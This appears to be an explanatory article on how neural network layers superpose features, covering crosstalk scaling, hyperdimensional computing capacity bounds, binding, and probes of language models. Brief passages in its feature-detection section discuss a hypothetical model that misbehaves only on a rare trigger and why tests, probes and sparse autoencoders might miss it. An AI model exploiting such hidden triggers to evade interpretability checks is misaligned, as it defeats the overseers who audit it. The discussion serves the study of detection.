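# How many concepts a neural network can superpose, and whether rare ones can go undetected

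## What does it mean for a network to superpose concepts?

A layer of a neural network superposes concepts when it represents more of them than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Much of this work involves looking for particular concepts in a model, such as deception or refusal, and overlap makes any one concept harder to pick out. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, though the main family of methods for extracting concepts from those models builds on it.

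### Activations and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activation vector, whose length is the width, d. A language model produces one such vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). In many layers, a simple nonlinear function then acts on each entry separately. The most important such function here is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Researchers usually call an entry a "neuron" only if it passes through such a function.

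Today's language models are mostly transformers, whose layers communicate through one shared vector, the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, each layer reads from the stream with a linear map and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

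No single entry of the residual stream has a special status. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match would leave the network's outputs unchanged. We therefore have no reason to expect a concept to sit in one entry, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction instead. A feature, in this sense, is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French", that has a direction in activation space. When the property is present, the network adds some multiple of that direction to the activation vector. A later layer (or a researcher) can read the feature back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A large positive total means that the feature is strongly present.

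This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates it into two claims. The first, linear representation, means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. A layer with this property can still lack the second, linear accessibility, which means that one dot product returns a feature's value to within a set error.

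The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has clear counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the days of the week, which two language models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. The weak form, that some features are directions, is safe to accept but gives little indication of whether any particular feature is one. Lee and colleagues also found that a substantial fraction of the papers that invoke the hypothesis simply assume it to justify their linear tools. The usual calculations of how many features fit into a layer also assume it, so they hold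 only for features that behave like directions.

### Three features in two dimensions

Take a layer with only two dimensions and three features to represent: French, music and arithmetic. Two directions at right angles would serve two of them perfectly and leave nothing for the third. The alternative is to space the three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- music: (−0.5, 0.87)
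- arithmetic: (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. It would be zero if they were at right angles, and this difference is their overlap. The table shows the results of the three dot products when each active feature has strength 1.

| Active features | Activation vector | French reads | Music reads | Arithmetic reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
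| French and music | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only French is active, its reading is correctly 1, but the other two readings are −0.5 instead of 0. An error in one feature's reading caused by other active features is called crosstalk, or interference. Here it is harmless because a ReLU turns both negative readings into zeros and leaves the 1 unchanged. When French and music are both active, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5, which a ReLU cannot correct. When all three features are active, their directions cancel, and the activation vector is the same as for an input with no features.

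The triangle works when one feature is active and fails when several are, so its usefulness depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. The triangle then fails only on the roughly 3 inputs in 10,000 where two or more features are active. A layer that used right angles and dropped arithmetic would fail on the 100 inputs in 10,000 where arithmetic comes up. The triangle's advantage shrinks as features become more common, and when each is active half the time, the two arrangements fail equally often. Overlap is therefore tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs.

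### Width, features, and features active at once

In the example, the width d is 2, the number of features m is 3, and the number of active features k varies from 1 to 3. People who ask how many concepts a network can hold may mean m or k, and the answers are very different.

Raising m, the number of features, requires more directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Only d directions can be exactly at right angles, but if a small fixed overlap is allowed, the number of available directions grows exponentially with d. There is therefore little room for extra directions in two dimensions, but a great deal in thousands. An inactive feature adds nothing to the activation vector, so it causes no crosstalk on that input. Raising k, the number of features active at once, reduces accuracy because each additional active feature adds error to every reading that overlaps with it. A layer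 can therefore have directions for far more features than it has dimensions, but can carry only a small share of those features at a time.

If all m features are equally common and each fires with probability p, the average number active at once, k, is p times m. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), for example, simulates 10,000 features of which 50 are active on an average input, so each fires on 0.5% of inputs. Doubling the number of features at that rate would double the number active at once. New features have to be rarer to avoid adding crosstalk, so in practice a wide layer has exponential room only for rare concepts.

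### The toy model of 2022

The word "superposition" owes its present use to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted to know whether a network would learn to overlap its features in this way without anyone building the overlap in. In a real model nobody knows the true list of features, so they made up the data. Each input x is a list of m numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero most of the time, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into d dimensions with a matrix W and then tries to rebuild it:

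h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i. Multiplying h by the transpose, Wᵀ, gives the dot product of h with each direction. Adding b shifts each dot product by a constant (the bias), and the ReLU sets any negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x′ and x, with each feature weighted by its importance.

Without the ReLU, the trained network never superposes. It keeps the d most important features at right angles and discards the rest, because crosstalk of either sign adds to the error. The ReLU can prevent some of this error. When features are rare, inputs with at most one active feature account for most of the loss. On these inputs, negative crosstalk adds no error, as in the triangle, because the ReLU sets it to zero. Positive crosstalk does add error, but a negative bias can push it below zero, where the ReLU removes it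 too.

For example, a network can represent five features in two dimensions by spacing their directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon, so that neighbouring directions overlap by +0.31. If the network lengthens each direction from 1 to about 1.2 and sets the bias to about −0.45, a feature at full strength reads 1 and its neighbours read 0. But the negative bias that removes this crosstalk also removes faint signals, so a feature below about a third of full strength reads 0 too.

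The trained networks learned a milder version of this solution. When features were dense, the network with five features and two dimensions represented only two of them. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five in a pentagon, with a slight negative bias and slightly lengthened directions. At intermediate levels of sparsity, which features are left out depends on how common and how important they are. Another experiment showed that small networks can also compute with superposed features, not only store them.

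In the experiments, ordinary training produces superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. The experiments don't show that language models meet these conditions, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their best evidence for superposition in real networks was indirect. Those networks contain many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain these neurons, but there are other possible explanations.

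Parts of the idea are much older. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers described distributed representations, in which many units together represent each concept. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found directions with meanings in word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Neither observation amounts to superposition, because a network could spread every feature over all its neurons and still have no more features than dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that studying a single feature can show that a representation is distributed, whereas a conclusive case for superposition requires identifying more features than there are neurons.

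### Looking for a feature

Researchers mostly use two kinds of tool to find features in trained models. The first, a probe, is a simple classifier for one concept chosen in advance. A researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, records the activation vectors, and fits a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it, and the probe may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept. A probe can also fail when the information is present. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The activations encoded the board, but in terms of whose piece was on each square rather than its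 color.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that approximates each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It needs no labels and no concept chosen in advance. An encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry, or latent, and a decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds the results. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope the latents that remain active match the network's own features. Dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, with under 1% active on any input, according to *DECODE* (2026). These figures can't be taken as estimates of m and k, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary and, in one popular variant, also fix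 the number of active latents, commonly between 32 and 150.

Testing a model's behaviour can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot verify that one is absent. A complete list of the model's features could support such negative claims, which makes it attractive for AI safety. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that being able to enumerate every feature would be a significant step towards confidence that a model will never, say, deliberately deceive. They also noted that some features must be very rare. Language models had learned information about several of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

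A dangerous behaviour could depend on an equally rare feature. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger that appears once in ten million tokens, and a single feature represents that trigger. Ordinary tests would almost never activate the feature. A probe could find it only if somebody already suspected the trigger and had examples of it. An SAE trained on a billion tokens of ordinary text would have to learn a latent for the feature from about a hundred tokens, even though latents for more common features would reduce its error more.

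## Where does crosstalk come from, and how fast does it grow?

Crosstalk comes from overlap between the directions of active features. If those directions are random, it grows with the square root of the number of active features. The mathematics comes from hyperdimensional computing, a field that represents symbols as long vectors and computes by adding, multiplying and comparing them. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) traces the field's ideas to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its best-known model is probably Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations. Ross Gayler named the field "vector symbolic architectures" in 2003, and Pentti Kanerva introduced the name "hyperdimensional computing" in 2009.

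The field's simplest operation is bundling, which means adding vectors so that the sum stays similar to each of them. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, give the example of a vector for the USA made by adding a random vector for "dollar" to a random vector for "Washington, DC". A large dot product with the vector for "dollar" then shows that the bundle contains it. (A plain sum doesn't record which item plays which role. For that the field uses a second operation, binding.)

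A layer that superposes features does the same arithmetic as hyperdimensional computing. The main difference is that its engineers choose the vectors, so they have a complete list of them, called the codebook, which researchers studying a language model lack.

### Adding random vectors

The overlap, or dot product, of two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. If we rotate the space until the first vector points along the first axis, the dot product doesn't change, and it equals the first entry of the second vector. This entry is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. The variance is therefore 1/d, and the standard deviation is its square root. At a width of 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

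Now suppose that k features are active, each at strength 1, with directions f₁ to fₖ. The activation vector is their sum, h. Reading an active feature, say the first, gives

f₁·h = 1 + (f₁·f₂ + … + f₁·fₖ)

and reading an absent feature with direction g gives

g·h = g·f₁ + g·f₂ + … + g·fₖ

The 1 is the signal and the other terms are crosstalk. Each crosstalk term is a random overlap with variance 1/d. The terms are independent, so their variances add, and the reading of an absent feature has variance k/d and standard deviation √(k/d). The error grows with √k, not k, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

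Take a width of 4,096 and a million features, and count a feature as present if its reading exceeds 0.5, halfway between the correct readings of 0 and 1. For wide layers the crosstalk is close to normally distributed, so we can work out how often it crosses the threshold:

| Active features (k) | Standard deviation of crosstalk | Expected false readings | Expected active features missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
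| 20 | 0.07 | 0.0000004 | almost 0 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 11,800 | 2.3 |

With 20 active features, we would expect about 4 false readings in 10 million activation vectors. With 100, we would expect about 690 in each vector. The crosstalk only slightly more than doubles, but this puts the threshold 3.2 standard deviations away instead of 7.2, and a normally distributed value passes 3.2 standard deviations far more often than 7.2.

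At k = 100, the layer still registers nearly all of the 100 active features, but it also gives 690 false readings. This is worst for rare features, because a feature's false readings don't become rarer when the feature does. The trigger from the previous section appears once in ten million tokens. Its direction would give about 6,900 false readings for every true one if 100 other features were active on each token, but practically none if 20 were.

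With k = 100, raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the expected number of false readings from 690 to about 4, but about 3 of the 100 active features then fall below it. A feature present at half strength passes this threshold only about one time in ten.

### Why the number of features hardly matters

The chance that crosstalk exceeds a threshold t is at most about exp(−t²d/2k). With m features to check, the expected number of false readings is at most m times this. To keep that number below some small δ, we need

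d ≥ (2k/t²) × ln(m/δ)

which for a threshold of 0.5 is 8k × ln(m/δ). The width has to grow in proportion to k, but only with the logarithm of m. Multiplying the number of features by 100 adds just 4.6 to the logarithm. In the example, the layer can have about 45 features active before we expect one false reading. With 100 million features instead of a million, it can still have 32. Doubling the number of active features, on the other hand, requires double the width.

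The logarithm is there because we are checking every feature. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2026), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, show this by relating bundling to sketching, a family of methods that compress long lists of numbers while roughly preserving lengths and dot products. We can represent the active features as a list v of m zeros and ones, with a one for each active feature. Bundling multiplies this list by a matrix whose columns are the feature directions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random matrices, this multiplication preserves the length of any given list to within a fraction ε, with failure probability δ, if d is of the order of ln(1/δ)/ε², which doesn't depend on the number of features.

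The dot product of two lists then has an error of at most about ε times the product of their lengths. A list with k ones has length √k and a list with a single one has length 1, so the error in reading one feature is at most about ε√k. To keep this below a half, ε must be about 1/(2√k), which again gives a width proportional to k. The ln m comes in only when we want all m readings to be right at once, because each reading then needs a failure probability of δ/m. Somebody with a probe for a single known feature doesn't have to prevent the other 999,999 possible mistakes, but can still get false readings of that feature.

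### Typical sets and worst-case sets

The calculation so far concerns a typical set of active features. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020), Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing prove bounds without the normal approximation and examine what is required for every possible set to be read correctly.

Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the codebook. If k features are active, crosstalk can't exceed kμ, so a threshold at half the signal never makes a mistake if μ is below 1/(2k). Among m random vectors in d dimensions, the largest overlap is of the order of √((ln m)/d), so the width d has to grow as k² ln m to keep μ below that limit. A width of order k ln m is enough if we only need to read one given set of active features correctly with high probability.

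At a width of 4,096, with a million features and a 1% chance of failure, their bound for a given set covers up to 26 active features, while the bound for all sets at once covers only 3. Almost every set of 26 features is harmless, but some much smaller sets are not. Someone who knew all the directions could pick about eight features whose overlaps with a ninth are all positive and unusually large, and together these would push the ninth's reading past 0.5. Random sampling would be very unlikely to find such a set.

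Thomas and colleagues find a similar gap for noise from outside the bundle. The combined effect of noise and crosstalk on a reading must stay below half the signal. Random noise spreads over all d dimensions, so very little of it falls along any particular feature's direction, but an adversary can point all of it along one. The simplest attack adds half of an absent feature's direction, which raises that feature's reading to the threshold. In the same example, the bounds allow random noise vectors about ten times as long as adversarial ones.

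### Other ways of adding

Real systems don't always use plain sums. Clarkson and colleagues analyse four architectures. The first adds vectors of random +1s and −1s, and the second also rounds each entry of the sum to +1 or −1. The third adds vectors that are mostly zeros with a few ones, and the fourth also caps each entry of the sum at 1.

The capped version is a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 for checking whether an item belongs to a set. Each item switches on a few bits, and an item counts as present if all its bits are on. Other items may have switched on those bits, so the filter can give false positives, but it never misses an item that is there. In a sum of positive and negative numbers, crosstalk can cause both false positives and misses.

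All four architectures need a width of the order of k ln(m/δ) to check whether a set of k symbols contains any particular one of m. Clarkson and colleagues state this directly for the rounded version, and their bounds on the overlap between two sets imply it for the other three when one set has a single member. The same dependence on k and m holds even when the system keeps only the sign of each entry, so it isn't specific to adding real numbers. Each sign still agrees with any one member's sign slightly more than half the time, by a margin of about 1/√k.

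In a 2023 preprint, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang show that if a system adds vectors one at a time and rounds the sum to signs after each addition, the first vector's margin over chance halves at every step. After ten vectors, each sign in the result matches the first vector's with probability 1/2 + 1/1,024. A transformer's residual stream avoids this particular loss because each layer adds to a running sum without rounding it.

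### How much a bundle can hold

In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) work out how much information a bundle carries, even if some readings are wrong. Their network stores a sequence of k symbols, each drawn from a codebook of m, in one vector. Before adding each new symbol, the network multiplies the running sum by a fixed matrix, so the number of multiplications marks a symbol's position. To read a position, the decoder undoes the matching number of multiplications, takes the dot product of the result with every symbol in the codebook and picks the symbol with the largest dot product.

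The correct symbol's reading is then normally distributed around a mean that lies s = √(d/k) standard deviations above the others. It has to beat m − 1 competitors, so for long sequences the accuracy is

accuracy = ∫ φ(x) × Φ(x + s)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. If s is zero, this gives 1/m, which is guessing. When accuracy is high, the formula reduces to roughly s² = 4 ln((m − 1)/2ε), where ε is the error rate. Since s² is d/k, we again get a width proportional to k and to the logarithm of m. In simulations the theory matched the measured accuracy closely for every combination of width, codebook size and sequence length that Frady and colleagues tried.

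At a width of 4,096, with a million symbols and 100 stored items, the formula gives an accuracy of about 93%. The crosstalk is identical to that behind the 690 false readings, but the decoder has an easier task because every position holds exactly one symbol, and it only has to pick which one. Frady and colleagues separately treat the harder task of detection, in which some positions may be empty. The decoder then needs a threshold for deciding whether a symbol is present, and it can make two kinds of error. Looking for a rare feature in a model is a detection task.

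The most information a bundle can carry is nearly 0.4 bits per neuron with 27 symbols (the letters and a space) and a little over 0.5 with large codebooks. Plate's earlier approximation, designed as a lower bound, gave about 0.11 bits per neuron for 27 symbols. The 0.4-bit maximum lies well into the range where many individual readings are wrong. At half a bit per neuron, 4,096 neurons carry about 2,000 bits, equivalent to 100 error-free choices from a million alternatives.

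The accuracy formula doesn't depend on how the entries of the random vectors are distributed. Setting most entries to zero weakens the signal and the crosstalk equally, so accuracy stays the same until some vectors have no nonzero entries left. White noise added when reading acts like extra symbols in the bundle. If the entries are +1 and −1, noise with variance 10 in each entry reduces accuracy as much as adding ten symbols.

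### Testing the theory on eleven architectures

Schlegel and colleagues compared eleven architectures. For each, they generated 1,000 random vectors, bundled k of them, with k between 2 and 50, and retrieved the k vectors most similar to the bundle. They varied the number of dimensions from 4 to 1,156 and repeated every experiment ten times.

The number of dimensions needed for 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of bundled vectors. A second experiment kept the number of bundled vectors at 10 and varied the size of the codebook. The codebook could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions without any loss of accuracy. Both results agree with the theory.

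The constants do differ between architectures. To retrieve 15 bundled vectors, they needed:

| Architecture | Dimensions |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse binary vectors | 320 |
| Complex numbers of length 1 | 330 |
| Random +1s and −1s, plain sum | 470 |
| Normally distributed real numbers | 510 |
| Real numbers from −1 to 1, sum cut off at −1 and 1 | 640 |
| Binary vectors (0 and 1), sum rounded | 750 |
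| Random +1s and −1s, sum rounded | 790 |

Some of the differences depend on what counts as a dimension. Schlegel and colleagues count a complex number as one, since an angle is enough to specify it. Frady and colleagues count it as two, and complex vectors then follow the same accuracy formula as the others. Rounding, however, does increase the number of dimensions required, from 470 to 790 with the same random signs.

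The decoder in these experiments is also told how many vectors are in the bundle, which is information a detector wouldn't have. With 15 vectors in 470 dimensions, crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 0.18. A detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would give two or three false readings from the 985 vectors that aren't in the bundle.

### Subtracting what has been recognised

A decoder can do better than one dot product per symbol. Once it has recognised some items, it can subtract their vectors from the bundle to remove their crosstalk, then read the rest again. Researchers call this "explaining away". *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee et al., 2023) compared ten decoders on sequences stored in 500 dimensions. The best combined subtraction with methods from compressed sensing, which look for a small set of codebook vectors that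 adds up to the bundle.

| Codebook size | Previous best (bits per dimension) | New best (bits per dimension) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

So the earlier theory's half a bit per neuron is a limit on simple decoding, and the vector contains considerably more information. To extract the extra information, the best decoders used several orders of magnitude more operations than the simplest one.

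Subtraction also depends on the first guesses being mostly right, because each wrong guess makes the decoder subtract a vector that was never in the bundle, which adds noise. Starting with the most confident guess and removing one item at a time reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. When Kleyko and colleagues limited the range of values of each entry in the bundle, plain explaining away did worse than the simple decoders it was built on, because it relies on the bundle being an exact sum.

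They also tried adjusting the reading vectors to allow for the expected overlaps between codebook vectors, which takes less computation. This helped a lot with 5 symbols and hardly at all with 100. A probe on a neural network can make the same kind of adjustment, since training may fit a direction that differs from the feature's own and picks up less crosstalk. But a probe is a single dot product, so it can't detect the other active features, subtract them and take a second reading. Neither can a single linear reading by a later layer.

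### From random vectors to trained networks

Crosstalk is a sum of overlaps for any set of directions, but deriving √(k/d) from that sum requires the directions to be random and unrelated to which features are active together. Training breaks both assumptions and could make crosstalk smaller or larger.

Random directions aren't the best possible. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) uses vectors designed with coding theory, and its decoder is guaranteed to recover the items in a bundle as long as the noise stays within certain limits. Training might also find a better arrangement, but there is little direct evidence in this literature. Frady and colleagues used gradient descent to train the encoding and decoding vectors of a network with 1,000 neurons, and the trained vectors never outperformed random ones. Training for too long made the network worse at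 storing long sequences. I wouldn't read much into this for language models, though, because the training data consisted of random symbols, with no patterns of co-occurrence for the network to exploit.

 Real text is full of such patterns.

It matters which features occur together, because crosstalk grows with the square root of the number of active features only if their overlaps partly cancel. Suppose 20 active features each overlap with an absent one by 0.05, about three times the typical random overlap at a width of 4,096. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel and the absent feature's reading is about 0.22, positive or negative. If all the overlaps are positive, they add up to 1, and the absent feature looks fully present. Related concepts are the most likely to cause this, since they tend to occur together and may also have similar directions. Kleyko and colleagues' survey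 lists similar vectors for similar objects as something useful representations should have. But a network could reduce crosstalk by placing features that often occur together at right angles and allowing overlaps between features that rarely do.

Real features also vary in strength. With random directions, the variance of crosstalk is the sum of the squared strengths divided by d, so one feature at strength 10 causes as much crosstalk as 100 features at strength 1. Crosstalk affects faint features most, because halving a feature's strength lowers its signal-to-noise ratio as much as quadrupling the number of active features. Even in the easy case from the start, with 20 features active at full strength and a width of 4,096, a feature at strength 0.2 would pass the threshold of 0.5 only about once in every 100,000 times it occurred. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch it half the time,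 but would also produce about 2,100 false readings from the other million features.

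## What does binding cost, and do language models bind this way?

Adding the vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" gives the same total whether the square is red or blue, because a sum doesn't record which properties go together. Binding solves this by combining each pair into its own vector before adding. However, recovering one half of a pair also returns noise from every other pair, and the noise grows quickly when structures contain other structures. Language models represent which properties go together, but no experiment so far shows them multiplying vectors as hyperdimensional computing does. The best evidence is for a different method, in which the model adds matching tags to separate tokens.

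### Binding and unbinding a pair

The simplest binding operation multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Here it is with random vectors of +1s and −1s, only eight entries long:

| Vector | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| red | 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1 |
| square | 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| blue | −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
| circle | 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 |
| red × square | 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
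| blue × circle | −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Sum of the two pairs | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, −2, −2 |
| Sum × square | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −2, 2, −2 |

We multiply the sum by "square" to find the square's colour, which gives the last row. Each entry of "square" is +1 or −1, so multiplying by it twice changes nothing, and the first pair turns back into "red". Nothing cancels in the second pair, which becomes another random-looking vector. If we divide dot products by 8, so that a perfect match scores 1, the last row scores 0.75 for "red" and −0.25 for each of the other three. Multiplying the sum by "circle" instead gives 0.75 for "blue" and −0.25 for "red".

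In this example the shape is the role and the colour is the filler. Plate's holographic reduced representations instead combine roles and fillers by circular convolution. Entry n of the result is the sum of all products of a role entry i and a filler entry j for which i + j equals n, wrapping around at the end of the vector. The usual way of undoing this recovers the filler only approximately. With normally distributed entries, even when there is only one pair, the recovered filler contains a noise vector about as long as the filler itself.

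A permutation shuffles the filler's entries, using a different fixed shuffle for each role, and reversing the shuffle recovers the filler exactly. More generally, each role can have an invertible matrix M. Binding multiplies the filler f by M, and multiplying the result by the inverse of M recovers f. Frady and colleagues' network from the previous section marks positions in a sequence this way.

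Once we fix the role, all four operations are matrix multiplications, so a trained weight matrix could easily bind a filler to a fixed role such as "previous word". Binding "red" to "square" is harder because both vectors come from the input, and a linear layer can't multiply two parts of its input.

### Noise from the other pairs

Suppose a bundle contains k pairs, with roles r₁ to rₖ and fillers f₁ to fₖ. Writing ⊙ for the elementwise product, unbinding the first role gives

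r₁ ⊙ (r₁ ⊙ f₁ + … + rₖ ⊙ fₖ) = f₁ + (r₁ ⊙ r₂ ⊙ f₂ + … + r₁ ⊙ rₖ ⊙ fₖ)

The filler comes back at full strength, together with k − 1 noise vectors. These act like crosstalk from other active features, so the noise in a single reading has a standard deviation of √((k − 1)/d). With 20 pairs and a width of 4,096, this is about 0.07, roughly the same as in a plain bundle of 20 features. But only about a twentieth of the recovered vector's squared length comes from the filler, and the rest is noise, which matters if the vector is the input to another step.

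The formula also assumes unrelated roles. If two roles overlap by 0.3, unbinding one of them returns the other's filler at strength 0.3.

A filler can be a bundle of pairs, as when the object of a sentence is a whole clause. If each of ten roles holds a bundle of ten pairs, the vector is a sum of 100 products. Reading a filler at the lower level then takes two unbindings, and the other 99 products add noise. A third level brings the total to 1,000 products. At a width of 4,096, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.05 with one level, 0.16 with two and 0.49 with three. With three levels, about 16% of absent fillers would pass a threshold of 0.5. Keeping the noise constant would require ten times the width for every extra level.

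Tensor products, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, avoid this noise but use more dimensions. Each is a table of numbers made by multiplying every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes how to recover the filler exactly. Each role gets a second vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with all the others, and multiplying the table by this vector returns that role's filler. Such vectors exist as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others.

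In effect, each role has its own slot, which doesn't reduce the noise if the total width is fixed. Dividing 4,096 dimensions among 20 roles leaves about 205 for each filler, and two random fillers in 205 dimensions overlap with a standard deviation of 0.07, the same as the noise from 20 superposed pairs. With 1,000 possible roles and only 20 in use at a time, each slot would have about four dimensions. The noise from elementwise binding would stay at 0.07 because it depends only on the pairs that are present.

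### Clean-up memory and resonator networks

A clean-up memory is a list of known vectors. After unbinding, the system compares the noisy result with every vector on the list and replaces it with the closest one, which removes the noise before the next step. If the list also includes the inner bundles of a nested structure, the noise at each step in the three-level example comes from nine other items instead of 999.

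A clean-up memory can only return vectors already on its list, so it can't help with a new inner bundle. It can also return the wrong vector, and nothing in that vector reveals the mistake. In the previous section's example with 100 stored items, picking the closest vector was right about 93% of the time, so three steps in a row would all be right about 80% of the time.

Unbinding also requires knowing all but one of the vectors in a product. Suppose we have the product of an unknown colour, an unknown shape and an unknown position, with 100 candidates for each. Checking every combination would take a million comparisons. Resonator networks, which Frady and other collaborators introduced in 2020, search more efficiently. Their first guess for each factor is the sum of all its candidates. To update the colour guess, they unbind the current guesses for shape and position from the product, then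 clean up the result using the list of colours. They update the other two guesses in the same way, and repeat until the guesses stop changing.

The guesses are not guaranteed to settle on the right answer, or to settle at all. In the inventors' tests, the number of combinations a network could search reliably grew roughly with the square of the width. If the input is a bundle of several products, the network has to find one product while the others act as noise, subtract it, and start again.

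### Descriptions that fit

Language models have no built-in binding operation, so training would have to produce one. Several studies show that bundling and binding can describe a model's weights or activations, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model uses those operations.

Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, made an early attempt to test for this kind of binding in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with a width of 768. They multiplied its embedding, attention and output matrices by their own transposes and found large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so the vectors in these matrices are nearly orthogonal. Binding by matrix multiplication works well with such matrices, but random matrices of this size would show the same pattern.

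Knittel and colleagues also tried to match each neuron's input weights with a sum of token embeddings, the model's input vectors. They used a greedy search to find tokens whose embeddings resembled the weights, keeping those that improved the match. For more than 80% of first-layer neurons, the sum reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the weights (1 would mean the same direction). This count includes contributions from attention heads. In the middle layers, only 30–50% of neurons reached 0.3.

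The first-layer result is less impressive than it looks because the search has so many tokens to choose from. If GPT-2's 50,257 token embeddings were random, the sum of the 20 closest to any arbitrary direction would have a similarity of about 0.5 to that direction. Knittel and colleagues don't report a baseline of this kind. The tokens the search selected are better evidence. For one neuron, they were mostly first names, and the interpretability site Neuronpedia describes the same neuron as responding to "first names of people". Some first-layer neurons therefore probably detect bundles of token directions, but this isn't evidence of binding. Knittel and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

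Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, looked for binding more directly. They gave six language models analogies with the last word missing, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :". They represented each of 2,996 concepts by a random vector of 4,096 signs, and built a target code for each analogy:

(denmark ⊙ krone) + (mexico ⊙ peso)

with the sum rounded to signs. Then they trained a separate network, with 55–71 million parameters, to predict this code from the language model's activations at the last token. If the prediction is good, multiplying it by "mexico" returns something close to "peso".

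For the best of the six models, the predicted codes had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the targets, compared with about 0.5 when the researchers shuffled the activations. On analogies with a different wording, the method retrieved the missing word 83% of the time on average, even though none of the language models ranked that word first in more than 48% of cases. On mathematical analogies, it found no concepts in about 90% of cases for the two models with a breakdown by type. In a second experiment, on question answering, the codes were bundles without binding, and the similarity was only 0.53.

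The elementwise products in this experiment come from the training targets. If the activations contain enough information to identify the concepts, the probe can do the multiplication itself. The activations may not even need to contain "peso", because the test analogies reuse word pairs from training and the probe could have learned that Mexico goes with peso. Shuffling the activations doesn't rule this out. The main design also translates only from activations to codes, so it can't test whether changing a binding would change the model's answer.

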